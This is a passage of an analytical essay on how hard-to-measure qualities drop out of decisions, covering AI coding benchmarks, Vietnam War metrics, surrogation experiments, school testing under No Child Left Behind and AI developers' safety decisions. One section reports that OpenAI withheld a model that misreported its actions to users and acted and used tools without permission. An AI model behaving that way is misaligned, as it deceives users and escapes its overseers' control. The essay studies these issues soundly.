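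OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported a similar audit of SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents reviewed them, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

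This time the engineers also found many tests that were too lenient. On 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, their most common complaint was that the tests checked too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass. The AI reviewers put the figure at 4.1%. Most of the other faults would tend to make a good solution fail. If they always did, no model could score above about 75% by the engineers' count, or 77% by the AI reviewers'. The best model had scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some tasks that the instructions did not properly explain, by guessing well or by having seen the code before.

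Strict and lenient tests have the same origin. OpenAI explains that the tests come from real projects, where a programmer wrote them to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues. The tests did not have to accept every other good solution or catch every bad one, because a maintainer would also read the code, a step that the benchmark omits.

The two kinds of error can partly cancel out in a total. A model that loses ten points to strict tests and gains ten from lenient ones gets the right total, even though some of its solutions were marked incorrectly. That total may be good enough for a rough ranking of models, but it is much less useful for finding out which jobs a model can do.

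### Results on work that people grade

Some evaluators ask people to judge the finished work instead of using an answer key. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent did so in 2.5% of projects, at a time when leading models were solving around three quarters of the problems on SWE-bench Verified.

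By November 2026, Anthropic had published results in which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the index, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. Nearly three fifths of the best model's projects still fell short of the professional standard. But an increase from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months is hard to reconcile with the idea that models improve only at what a program can check.

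In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe how researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, tested models on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. They graded the results by the standards they apply to human work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65% of the marks in the grading scheme. An employer would not necessarily accept 65% of their work, because a report that meets two thirds of the requirements may still need a person to redo it.

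METR's report of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, covers both kinds of task. On problems with checkable answers, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

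The models did less well where the work called for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. In the other, they designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. A year earlier, models had been "clearly below the bar" on this task, and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar". Yet Newsroom America also reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models have clearly improved at the task, but if both reports are accurate, a design can be rated above the bar without being useful.

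OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how agents perform on its own researchers' work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of training-run checks but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a model after training). Code is usually easier to check than most other work, so the poor coding result doesn't fit a simple division between tasks a program can score and tasks it can't. Some tasks are harder than others, so a lower score on real work is not always the fault of the scoring.

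### Models, prompts and the measure

METR's researchers limit the conclusions they draw from their March study. They don't claim that models can't write code that maintainers would accept, and they think better prompting could probably fix many of the faults. They also don't claim to have compared models with people on equal terms, since each model had one attempt at a problem, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and tries again. They think benchmarks have some value, including for comparing models, but they object to taking a score of 60% to mean that a model can handle 60% of the problems in real software. They want forecasters to treat benchmarks as one piece of evidence among several.

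To measure how much of the gap is due to prompting, researchers could give each model the project's style guide and one round of comments from a maintainer, then ask the maintainers to judge the revised code. If the acceptance rate rose to match the test score, the models had the ability all along. METR did not do this in either study. The August researchers noticed that each fault looked easy to fix separately, for example by telling the agent that it had forgotten the documentation. But every attempt they read had at least three kinds of fault, and a maintainer would want all of them fixed.

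Better prompts would not improve the measure, however. If a model starts writing clear, well-documented code after a reminder, its score on SWE-bench Verified stays the same, because the tests don't check for clarity or documentation. The gap between the two scores depends on the model, so it can disappear with one model and return with the next while the test remains just as narrow.

Training may be part of the explanation too. METR suggested in 2025 that models trained on verifiable rewards might do better on work that a program can score than on work it can't. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly warns that most of the evidence for faster progress since the reasoning models of 2024 comes from programming and mathematics, which suit this kind of training. Progress on harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much. The IFBench experiments are direct evidence that such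 training can do damage, because models' answers got worse as they learned to satisfy more constraints. But it doesn't have to, since the main improvement between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet was in code quality, which the tests don't measure. METR also pointed out that if model judges can supply useful rewards for the harder-to-check parts of a job, developers could train on those parts as well.

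The evidence on whether the gap is closing is weaker than the evidence that it exists. In METR's March study, scores from the tests rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than scores from the maintainers. The standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn alone, the maintainers' scores rose faster. METR treats these results as only a hint that real usefulness is growing more slowly than the test scores.

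Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between benchmark results and performance at work is growing. He compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length that benchmark results predict. The predicted length is 33 times the observed length at OpenAI and 41 times at Google, and the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October 2026. The comparison is indirect, because Naam estimates the predicted lengths from the models' scores on a general index of benchmarks. Real work in these companies is also messier than a benchmark task, so the difference isn't due to scoring alone. Still, the figures are a good reason not to assume that a model with a 27-hour time horizon can do 27 hours of ordinary office work.

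Naam's conclusion and the rapid rise on the Remote Labor Index are compatible, partly because they use different units. Percentages stop at 100, so once a model gets 80% or 90% on an automatically scored benchmark, its results on work that people grade will catch up even if its checkable skills are still improving faster. A time horizon has no upper limit, so if it doubles every few months on benchmark tasks and more slowly at work, the ratio between the two keeps growing even though agents are getting better at both.

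A firmer answer would require people to grade the same kinds of work by the same standard across successive generations of models. That is slow, and new models are released in the meantime. The newest model in METR's March study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, was about six months old when the results came out. Matt Putz, who worked on METR's November report, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

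## How unmeasured things drop out of decisions

Evaluators usually know what a measure leaves out when they adopt it. Later readers may not, because tables and headlines give the score without the footnote about what it omits.

Part of the mistake is confusing finding nothing with not looking. Suppose a school inspector thinks there is a 20% chance that a school's pupils can't write a coherent argument. If they can't, reading 30 essays would show it nine times out of ten, and if they can, the essays will look fine. If he reads the essays and finds nothing wrong, he should lower the chance to about 2%, which is (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8). If he looks only at spelling scores, which would be the same whether or not the pupils can write an argument, he should leave it at 20%. But if his report lists only the problems he found, it won't mention argument in either case. A minister reading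 it has grounds to take the omission as good news only if the inspector read the essays.

Yankelovich thought people could go further and deny that the unmeasured thing exists. He took his example from the Vietnam War.

### Body counts and hamlet grades in Vietnam

American commanders in Vietnam had no front line to follow on a map. General William Westmoreland, who led them from 1964 to 1968, planned to win by attrition, which meant killing enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South, could replace them. Enemy dead were therefore the obvious thing to count. The practice was older than McNamara's time at the Pentagon. *Body Counts and "Success" in the Vietnam and Korean Wars* (Gartner and Myers, 1995) describes how the army turned to body counts in Korea after the front there stopped moving.

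In Vietnam, the units that did the fighting also reported the body counts, and high totals could help an officer's career. For his book *The War Managers* (1977), Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed army generals who had served there. Of those who replied, 61% said the counts were often inflated, and only 2% considered the kill ratio based on them a valid measure of progress. They answered in 1974, after American troops had left, so hindsight may have made them more critical.

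A body count also depends on who counts as an enemy. In Operation Speedy Express, a six-month campaign in the Mekong Delta that began in December 1968, the 9th Infantry Division reported nearly 11,000 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 bodies. Defenders said that many guerrillas were unarmed, or were killed at night or by aircraft, when soldiers could not collect their weapons. An internal army inquiry later found a fairly solid case for 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties.

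In 1966, McNamara asked the CIA to design the Hamlet Evaluation System to measure who controlled the countryside, which the body count did not show. From January 1967, American district advisers graded some 12,000 hamlets from A to E every month, using 18 indicators of security and development. An adviser might have dozens of hamlets to grade. Few advisers spoke good Vietnamese, and they often relied on local officials who wanted high grades. The grades covered control and public services but not whether villagers wanted the government to win.

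At the end of 1967, about two thirds of the population lived in places graded "relatively secure", and American officials cited the figure as evidence of progress. Within weeks, communist forces attacked most of South Vietnam's provincial capitals in the Tet offensive. The CIA had not designed the system to predict attacks, so the offensive doesn't prove the grades wrong, but it does show that they were weak support for the officials' optimism.

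The scores also affected where bombs fell. In the later years of the war, advisers answered detailed questions about each hamlet, and a computer combined the answers into a score and rounded it. Planners saw only the rounded score. In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018), Dell and Querubin compared hamlets whose scores lay just above and just below a rounding threshold. The hamlets were otherwise much alike, but those whose scores were rounded down were bombed more, and the bombing increased Viet Cong activity. Planners who saw the exact scores would have had little reason to treat these hamlets differently.

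One large omission was deliberate. In 1967, the CIA analyst Sam Adams argued that the US military command in Vietnam was greatly underestimating the enemy, partly because of how it treated the part-time village militias that laid mines and booby traps. The command wanted to leave the militias out of the total, arguing that they were not an offensive force and that nobody could count them reliably. But in an August cable, Westmoreland's deputy, Creighton Abrams, also objected that including them would add more than 100,000 to the published figure just when the command had been projecting "an image of success". The official intelligence estimate that November left the militias out, on the grounds that the evidence did not allow a confident figure.

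The officials in this dispute argued about the militias for months, but people who later read only the total were at risk of overlooking them.

### How well McNamara fits the fallacy

Rufus Phillips, who worked for the counter-insurgency expert Edward Lansdale, tells a story in *Why Vietnam Matters* (2008) that closely fits Yankelovich's account. In early 1962, Lansdale told McNamara that his list of metrics lacked an "x-factor". McNamara pencilled it in and asked what it was. When Lansdale said it was the feelings of ordinary Vietnamese people, McNamara rubbed it out and remarked sarcastically that he couldn't measure it.

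In his memorandum to President Johnson of 14 October 1966, McNamara included morale and inspiration among his reasons for pessimism about the Vietnam War, though he had no good measure of either. He wrote that he saw no reasonable way to end the war soon and no sign that the enemy's morale was about to break. He also wrote that the Americans had not found a way of "training and inspiring" the South Vietnamese into effective action.

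Robert McNamara's analysts used numbers to argue against the American strategy in Vietnam. In May 1967, Alain Enthoven, who ran the Pentagon's systems analysis office, told McNamara that the enemy had started the shooting in over 90% of company-sized firefights. An enemy that chooses when to fight can limit its own losses, so sending more American troops would not necessarily kill more of its soldiers. In *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), Enthoven and his colleague Wayne Smith argue that the war suffered from too little analysis. In *In Retrospect* (1995), McNamara defends himself by arguing that some things, such as honour and beauty, can't be quantified, but that loss of life should be counted in a war of attrition. All three men were defending their own records, so the documents from 1966 and 1967 are better evidence.

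Vietnam therefore supports the first half of Yankelovich's account better than the second. American officials measured what was easy to measure and gave doubtful numbers to things that were not. The evidence that McNamara came to think unmeasured things unimportant or non-existent is much weaker. Instead, information was often lost as it passed from one person to another. An official in Washington might see a percentage without knowing that an adviser considered the grade behind it a guess.

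More measurement might not have helped. Gregory Daddis, a historian and former army officer, argues in *No Sure Victory* (2011) that the army collected many indicators without working out which ones mattered. The case also cannot show that bad statistics lost the war, because by late 1966 McNamara had told President Johnson that it was going badly, and Johnson still sent more troops.

### Experiments on surrogation

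Historical documents rarely show whether an official has forgotten what a number stands for or just finds it useful, but experiments can provide better evidence. The accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler study surrogation, in which managers lose sight of a goal and act as though the measure were the goal. For example, a hotel that wants satisfied guests might track their satisfaction with a survey. A manager who surrogates would choose a change that raises the survey score over one that pleases guests more, believing that this served the hotel's strategy. A manager who knew the difference might make the same choice to earn a bonus tied to the score, but that would not be surrogation.

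The researchers explain this through what psychologists call attribute substitution. When a question is hard ("are our guests satisfied?"), people tend to answer an easier one ("what was the survey score?") without noticing the switch.

In *Lost in Translation* (2012), participants played managers at a company with a strategy and measures of it, and the researchers varied how the managers were paid. Those whose pay depended on a single measure were more prone to surrogation, or treating the measure as the goal, than those whose pay didn't depend on it. Paying people on several measures of the same goal reduced the effect. A likely reason is that two measures of one goal sometimes give conflicting results, so people notice that neither is the goal.

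*Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013) reports an experiment that varied whether participants helped choose the strategy. Those who did were less likely to surrogate, or treat the measures as if they were the strategy itself. Comparing strategies requires thinking about what each is for, whereas someone who receives a strategy along with its measures can skip that step.

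Both papers compare groups of people in an invented business task. They are good evidence that pay and involvement affect how people think about a measure. But they don't show how many real managers surrogate or how much it costs their employers. The participants also had far less time to learn what a measure misses than someone who has worked with it for years.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

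If AI developers ignored everything that is hard to measure, OpenAI would probably have released GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without human help, and that OpenAI had planned to launch it in October 2026. The company had described it as state-of-the-art in fields including software engineering and science. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

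Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that Astra had got worse in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

OpenAI thus gave up a launch over honesty and restraint, which ordinary coding benchmarks don't cover but for which it had other tests. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting its actions. Alignment in general has no answer key, but these parts are easier to check than most. An evaluator can compare a model's account of its work with a log of what it did. Comparing the model with an earlier one also helps, because a company can see that honesty has declined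 without deciding how much honesty is enough.

The decision is evidence that a measured safety problem can outweigh better results elsewhere, but we can learn little from it about problems OpenAI had no test for. For example, if Astra also tended to encourage users' bad choices and no evaluation covered this, the fault could have influenced the decision only if a staff member happened to notice it.

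### Anthropic and the factor of two

Anthropic has had to judge how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, which is even harder to measure. It treats large speed-ups as a warning sign because a model that accelerates the development of its successors could leave too little time to make them safe. Its threshold, as SiliconANGLE quotes it, is "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates".

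Evaluators can treat a missing answer as a negative one. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field, based partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that Anthropic had counted one person's missing response to a question as a "no". METR also criticised the survey's sample size and framing, and considered the evidence inadequate to support the conclusion.

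METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because there were no public reports of the model automating any key field. This is also an argument from silence, but a better one. Many people outside Anthropic were using Opus 4.6, and someone would probably have noticed if it could automate a whole field, so the lack of reports is some evidence that it couldn't. The missing survey response isn't evidence either way.

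By August the estimate was close to the threshold. Anthropic's public report that month described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR was allowed to read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

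A factor of 1.97 is less than two, so the public statement was accurate on that indicator. But nobody can measure research progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2.03. The threshold let a trivial difference decide between a yes and a no, much as rounding did for the hamlets in Vietnam. Anthropic did publish a warning about its uncertainty, which SiliconANGLE quotes as "less confident in this assessment" than before, but the public did not learn how close the estimate was to the threshold.

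METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, and also said that those models might plausibly have already crossed the warning threshold.

Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. Its policy covers a speed-up that the company observes or expects. Anthropic said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

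This is nearly the opposite of the McNamara fallacy, because Anthropic declared a threshold met without waiting for a conclusive measurement. The policy's wording made that easier. If the threshold had applied only to observed speed-ups, the company could have spent months arguing over whether the true figure was 1.9 or 2.1.

Anthropic's motives are less clear. It was preparing to sell shares, which gave it legal reasons to disclose risks, and METR's findings had just put it under public pressure. Relying on expectations also let Anthropic declare the threshold met without admitting that its models had crossed it in the summer.

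The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a company would change or sidestep such a threshold if a model crossed it in a seemingly harmless way, but would treat a plainly risky model as having crossed it even if it technically had not. November's declaration is compatible with the second half of his prediction. The first half is harder to test. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report, but a company can have good reasons to revise a rule.

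### What METR saw and readers could not

METR based its criticism on an unusually close look at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied internal data and held about 15 interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised by a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3.

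The public part of the evidence is an index that Anthropic calculates from benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, a judgement that Bot Mutiny notes METR labelled substantially uncertain. Although Yankelovich might have called this an arbitrary number for something nobody can measure, a rough figure gives other people something definite to dispute. The danger is that people will repeat the figure without mentioning its uncertainty.

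At least one summary of METR's main finding has already dropped its restriction to well-defined tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) keeps the restriction and warns that the results may not apply to more complex work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists, among METR's central conclusions, that capabilities are advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate. The list mentions the wide uncertainty but not the kind of task, so a reader could overlook poorly specified tasks even if Mowshowitz thinks they matter.

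Other evidence is missing because Anthropic removed it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Readers therefore can't check the central judgement. They also can't assume that the redacted evidence all supports the same conclusion, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

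Listing the evidence that can't be discussed is still better than leaving an unexplained gap, as the hamlet percentages did. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know, for example, that it saw details of bottlenecks and estimates of algorithmic progress.

As part of the assessment, METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The assessment therefore gives no evidence either way on whether safety research gets enough computing power, which matters a good deal if progress really has doubled in speed.

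### How far the cases generalise

The decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic show that developers sometimes let a hard-to-measure property count, but not how often. Both companies announced these decisions, whereas a company that releases a model without considering some untested property has nothing to announce and may not know that it made a choice. Zeff calls the Astra decision a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety. Such cases may be rare because safety concerns seldom prevail, because most models pass, or because companies usually fix problems before anyone outside hears of them.

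Two companies are also a poor sample of all developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both have staff whose job is to test for deception and similar problems, and Anthropic let METR examine unusually sensitive data. A developer without such staff would have had no test result to weigh against Astra's capabilities.

Collecting better evidence would have to start before a release. Developers could write down which properties they consider important but can't yet test, and what they would do if they suspected a problem. Researchers could then follow many releases and compare these lists with the faults users later find. If suspected faults delayed releases only when a test had produced a number, that would be direct evidence of measurability bias in release decisions.

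## Why effort moves to scored tasks, and how curricula narrow

People can know exactly what a measure leaves out and still neglect it. Suppose a teacher thinks science matters as much as reading, but her school's rating comes to depend on reading alone. She can still believe this, but each hour she spends on science takes an hour from the subject that could get the school into trouble. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out when such pressure does and doesn't pull people away from unmeasured work.

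### A teacher with two subjects

Economists call the person who wants work done the principal and the person who does it the agent. Older models of incentives usually gave the agent a single task, so paying for results could make him work harder but could not draw him away from other work. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the agent several tasks, some of which the principal can't measure, so pay also affects how he divides his attention. One of their main examples was a then-current dispute over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. In the model, such pay can make teachers work harder, as supporters said, and also lead them to give up on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills in the test, as opponents said.

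Suppose a teacher divides her effort between reading, which has a test, and science, which has none, spending a₁ units on reading and a₂ on science. She cares about both subjects, so each unit of effort on either is worth 1 to her without any bonus. The school board pays her a bonus of v for each unit of effort on reading. The burden of her effort, in tiredness and lost evenings, is ½(a₁² + a₂²) + ½a₁a₂. Because of the squares, each further unit of effort on a subject adds more to the burden than the last. The final term means that effort on one subject adds more to the burden the more she spends on the other, since both draw on the same working week.

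She adds effort to a subject until the burden of one more unit equals its benefit to her. For reading, that happens when a₁ + ½a₂ = 1 + v, and for science when a₂ + ½a₁ = 1. Solving the two equations gives a₁ = (2 + 4v)/3 and a₂ = (2 − 2v)/3.

| Bonus on reading | Effort on reading | Effort on science | Total value if both matter equally | Total value if science matters three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
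| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Her effort on science falls to zero, although she cares about it as much as before and nobody has cut its reward. With a bonus of 1, she puts 2 units of effort into reading, and by then the strain of even a first moment of science would equal the value she sees in it.

If the subjects matter equally, the bonus raises the total value of her teaching from 1.33 to 2. If science matters three times as much as reading, the bonus lowers the total from 2.67 to 2. Her effort on reading triples either way, so a board that looked only at reading results could not tell whether the bonus had raised or lowered the total.

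These totals leave out the cost of her effort, which rises from 0.67 to 1.17 and then to 2. If a unit of teaching is worth only the 1 that she already allows for, the extra work costs more than it is worth. A bonus makes sense when a unit is worth more than 1. Suppose each unit in either subject is worth 2. Value minus cost is then 2 without a bonus, 2.17 with a bonus of 0.5 and 2 again with a bonus of 1, so a moderate bonus is best.

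Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a general rule for setting the bonus. If the reading test is perfectly accurate, the best bonus is the value of reading that the teacher overlooks, minus a fraction of the value of science that she overlooks. The fraction measures how strongly the two subjects compete for her effort. Here it is a half, so the best bonus is 1 − ½ × 1 = 0.5. Ignoring science would give a bonus of 1. If the test is inaccurate, the best bonus is smaller still, because her pay then depends partly on luck and a cautious teacher needs compensation for that risk.

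When a job includes vital work that isn't measured, the best bonus for the measured work can be zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home improvement contracts rarely reward finishing on time, even though delays are common and easy to measure. A builder rushing to earn a bonus might skimp on care and courtesy, which the owner can't write into a contract.

All of this assumes that the two subjects compete. Suppose instead that better readers learn science more easily, so that teaching one subject makes it less work to teach the other. The last term of the cost then changes from +½a₁a₂ to −½a₁a₂. Without a bonus, the teacher now puts 2 units into each subject. With a bonus of 1 for reading, she puts 3.33 into reading and 2.67 into science, so the bonus increases the teaching of both. The model alone therefore doesn't show whether testing harms untested subjects, because that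 depends on whether they compete with the tested ones or benefit from them.

### Time taken from untested subjects

American schools provide the most evidence on that question. According to ASCD's *High-Stakes Testing Narrows the Curriculum*, from 1987 to 2003 the average public elementary school spent about two hours a day on language arts, one hour on mathematics and half an hour each on science and social studies. The No Child Left Behind Act then required states to report whether each school was making "adequate yearly progress" in reading and mathematics, and schools that repeatedly fell short faced sanctions that could end in restructuring.

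The Center on Education Policy (2006), a Washington group that studied the law, reported that most districts had cut time in other subjects to make room for reading and mathematics. Davis (2006) puts the share at 71%, from a survey of 299 districts. A year later, the Center surveyed 349 districts and found a share of 44%.

The two surveys probably got different results because they asked different questions, rather than because schools had changed in a year. *Focus on 2 R's Cuts Time for the Rest, Report Says* (Dillon, 2007) reports this explanation from Jack Jennings, the group's president. The first survey asked whether districts had reduced time in other subjects "to a great extent", "somewhat", "minimally" or "not at all", and the 71% included those that answered "minimally". The second asked whether time in each subject had gone up, gone down or stayed the same, and by how many minutes.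 Jennings thought districts with cuts of ten minutes a day or less might have answered "stayed the same".

The Center on Education Policy's *Instructional Time in Elementary Schools* (2008) reports the cuts by subject. Its averages cover only the districts that made cuts. To estimate the loss across all districts, the last column below multiplies each average by the share of districts that made the cut.

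| Subject or period | Districts that cut it | Average cut in those districts (minutes a week) | Cut as a share of earlier time | Average over all districts (minutes a week) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social studies | 36% | 76 | 32% | 27 |
| Science | 28% | 75 | 33% | 21 |
| Recess | 20% | 50 | 28% | 10 |
| Art and music | 16% | 57 | 35% | 9 |
| Physical education | 9% | 40 | 35% | 4 |

In districts that cut science, children lost a third of their science lessons, but most districts reported no cut. Dillon's newspaper article gave nearly the same minutes of science as the average for elementary schools in general, which made the typical loss look about three times as large as the survey implies.

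The same calculation gives an average gain over all districts of about 82 minutes a week for English and 40 for mathematics. These gains total about 122 minutes, while the listed cuts total about 71. Some of the other 50 or so minutes may have come from small cuts that districts rounded down to zero, as Jennings suggested. Some may have come from a longer school day, as the education secretary, Margaret Spellings, argued at the time.

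Her department sent its evidence to a reporter, who summarised it in Education Week's *The Ed. Department's Read on Curriculum Research* (2007). A quarter of elementary schools had lengthened instruction for all pupils between the 2003–04 and 2004–05 school years, and no more than 2% had cut art, music or physical education by half an hour a week or more. The evidence on cuts covers only one year, two years after the law took effect, and omits science and social studies, the subjects districts most often cut.

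Greg Forster of the Friedman Foundation, which campaigns for school choice, told Davis that the 2006 survey simply repeated "the party line of the school system". His criticism was reasonable, since district officials who disliked the law had a reason to blame it for lost art lessons. Asking people how a policy has changed their work also encourages them to look for changes.

Dee, Jacob and Schwartz (2012), in *The Effects of NCLB on School Resources and Practices*, avoided both problems. They used a federal survey that asked elementary and middle school teachers in 1994, 2000, 2004 and 2008 how many hours they taught each subject, without mentioning the law. The federal law brought less change to states that had introduced similar penalties in the 1990s. The study compared how far those states departed from their earlier trend with how far states where penalties were new departed from theirs.

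The law raised the share of teaching time for reading and mathematics by 3.6 percentage points, or roughly 45 minutes a week, from a base of about 74%. Most of the gain went to reading. The share for science fell by 1.7 points and the share for social studies by 1.9, while total teaching time in the four subjects did not change detectably. In schools where more than half the pupils qualified for free lunches, the share for social studies fell by 3.5 points.

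Dee and colleagues call these effects "fairly modest". They convert to about 22 minutes a week for science and 25 for social studies, close to the 21 and 27 that the district survey implies when its cuts are averaged over all districts. The alarming figures and the modest ones describe the same change, averaged over different groups of schools. The close match is partly luck, because one study estimates the effect of the law and the other reports every change since 2002. Still, it suggests that the district officials were not exaggerating much.

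Before the law, ASCD reports, some states tested different subjects in different years, and teachers there emphasised whichever subjects were due for testing that year. Their views on the importance of science are unlikely to have changed on the same timetable, so the tests must have shifted some of the effort. Schools may also have come to think reading and mathematics more important, a view that some educators hold, as Klein (2007) reports in *Survey*.

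### How the form of the test changes the lessons

A curriculum includes content and teaching methods as well as time. *High-Stakes Testing and Curricular Control* (Au, 2007) combined 49 studies in which researchers interviewed or observed American teachers under high-stakes tests. In 34 of them, teachers or schools narrowed the content they taught. In 24, teachers broke knowledge into separate pieces that matched the test, and in 32 they lectured more. One Massachusetts teacher compared the writing lessons to "paint-by-numbers".

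The studies' findings were mixed. In 14, teachers added content, though seven of those also reported narrowing. Two studies found no change. Much of the added content was reading and writing practice in history lessons. New York's history exam, for instance, included an essay based on historical documents, so teachers prepared pupils for it by teaching them to weigh sources. In states with poorly designed writing tests, however, pupils wrote formulaic five-paragraph essays.

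Au counted studies rather than classrooms. Researchers who study the effects of testing tend to choose places where they expect to find some, and Au acknowledges that his collection leans towards cases of change. He could not tell whether teachers narrowed their lessons all year or only in the weeks before a test, which greatly affects how much children lose. The collection is therefore better evidence of how teaching changes than of how often it does. It shows teachers dropping whole subjects and rearranging the work within a subject, and that rearrangement can make scores overstate learning.

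### Pupils near the pass mark

A school can also move effort between pupils. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and a teacher has time to give one pupil extra lessons worth ten marks. One pupil is on course for 30, another for 57 and a third for 85. The lessons will raise the school's pass rate only if they go to the pupil on 57. If the school is scored only on passes, helping either of the others does no more for its score than teaching an untested subject.

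In *Left Behind by Design* (2010), Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach compared Chicago fifth-graders who took the Illinois state test in 2002, when its results first counted under the federal law, with those who had taken it a year earlier. They allowed for how well each child had done in third grade. Scores rose noticeably for children in the middle of the range but not for those who had started furthest behind. The same thing had happened after Chicago introduced a similar system in 1996.

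Dee and colleagues recount that in 2005, teachers and administrators in California, Georgia and Pennsylvania told RAND Corporation researchers that they were concentrating on "bubble kids", the pupils just short of the pass mark.

National results fit this pattern less well. An earlier study by Dee and Jacob, which Dee and colleagues summarise, found that the law raised mathematics scores for both low- and high-performing pupils. Pass marks differed between states, and where the mark was low, weak pupils could be the ones close to passing. Better teaching materials or longer working hours could also have helped everyone in a class, whichever pupils the teacher was targeting. The Chicago results are therefore good evidence that schools can neglect the weakest pupils under a pass-rate system, but they don't show that most American schools did.

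### Gains under the same law

The law's supporters had evidence beyond pass rates. Dee and Jacob (2010), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools*, concluded that the law had improved mathematics among younger pupils, particularly disadvantaged ones. In their related study, fourth-graders gained 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. The scores came from a national test that carried no penalties for schools, so teachers had little reason to prepare children for it.

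Studies of other systems of this kind have less striking results but mostly agree. *Is Test-Driven External Accountability Effective?* (2008) combined 76 estimates from 14 studies and found a modest positive effect on achievement but no significant effect on the gap between racial groups.

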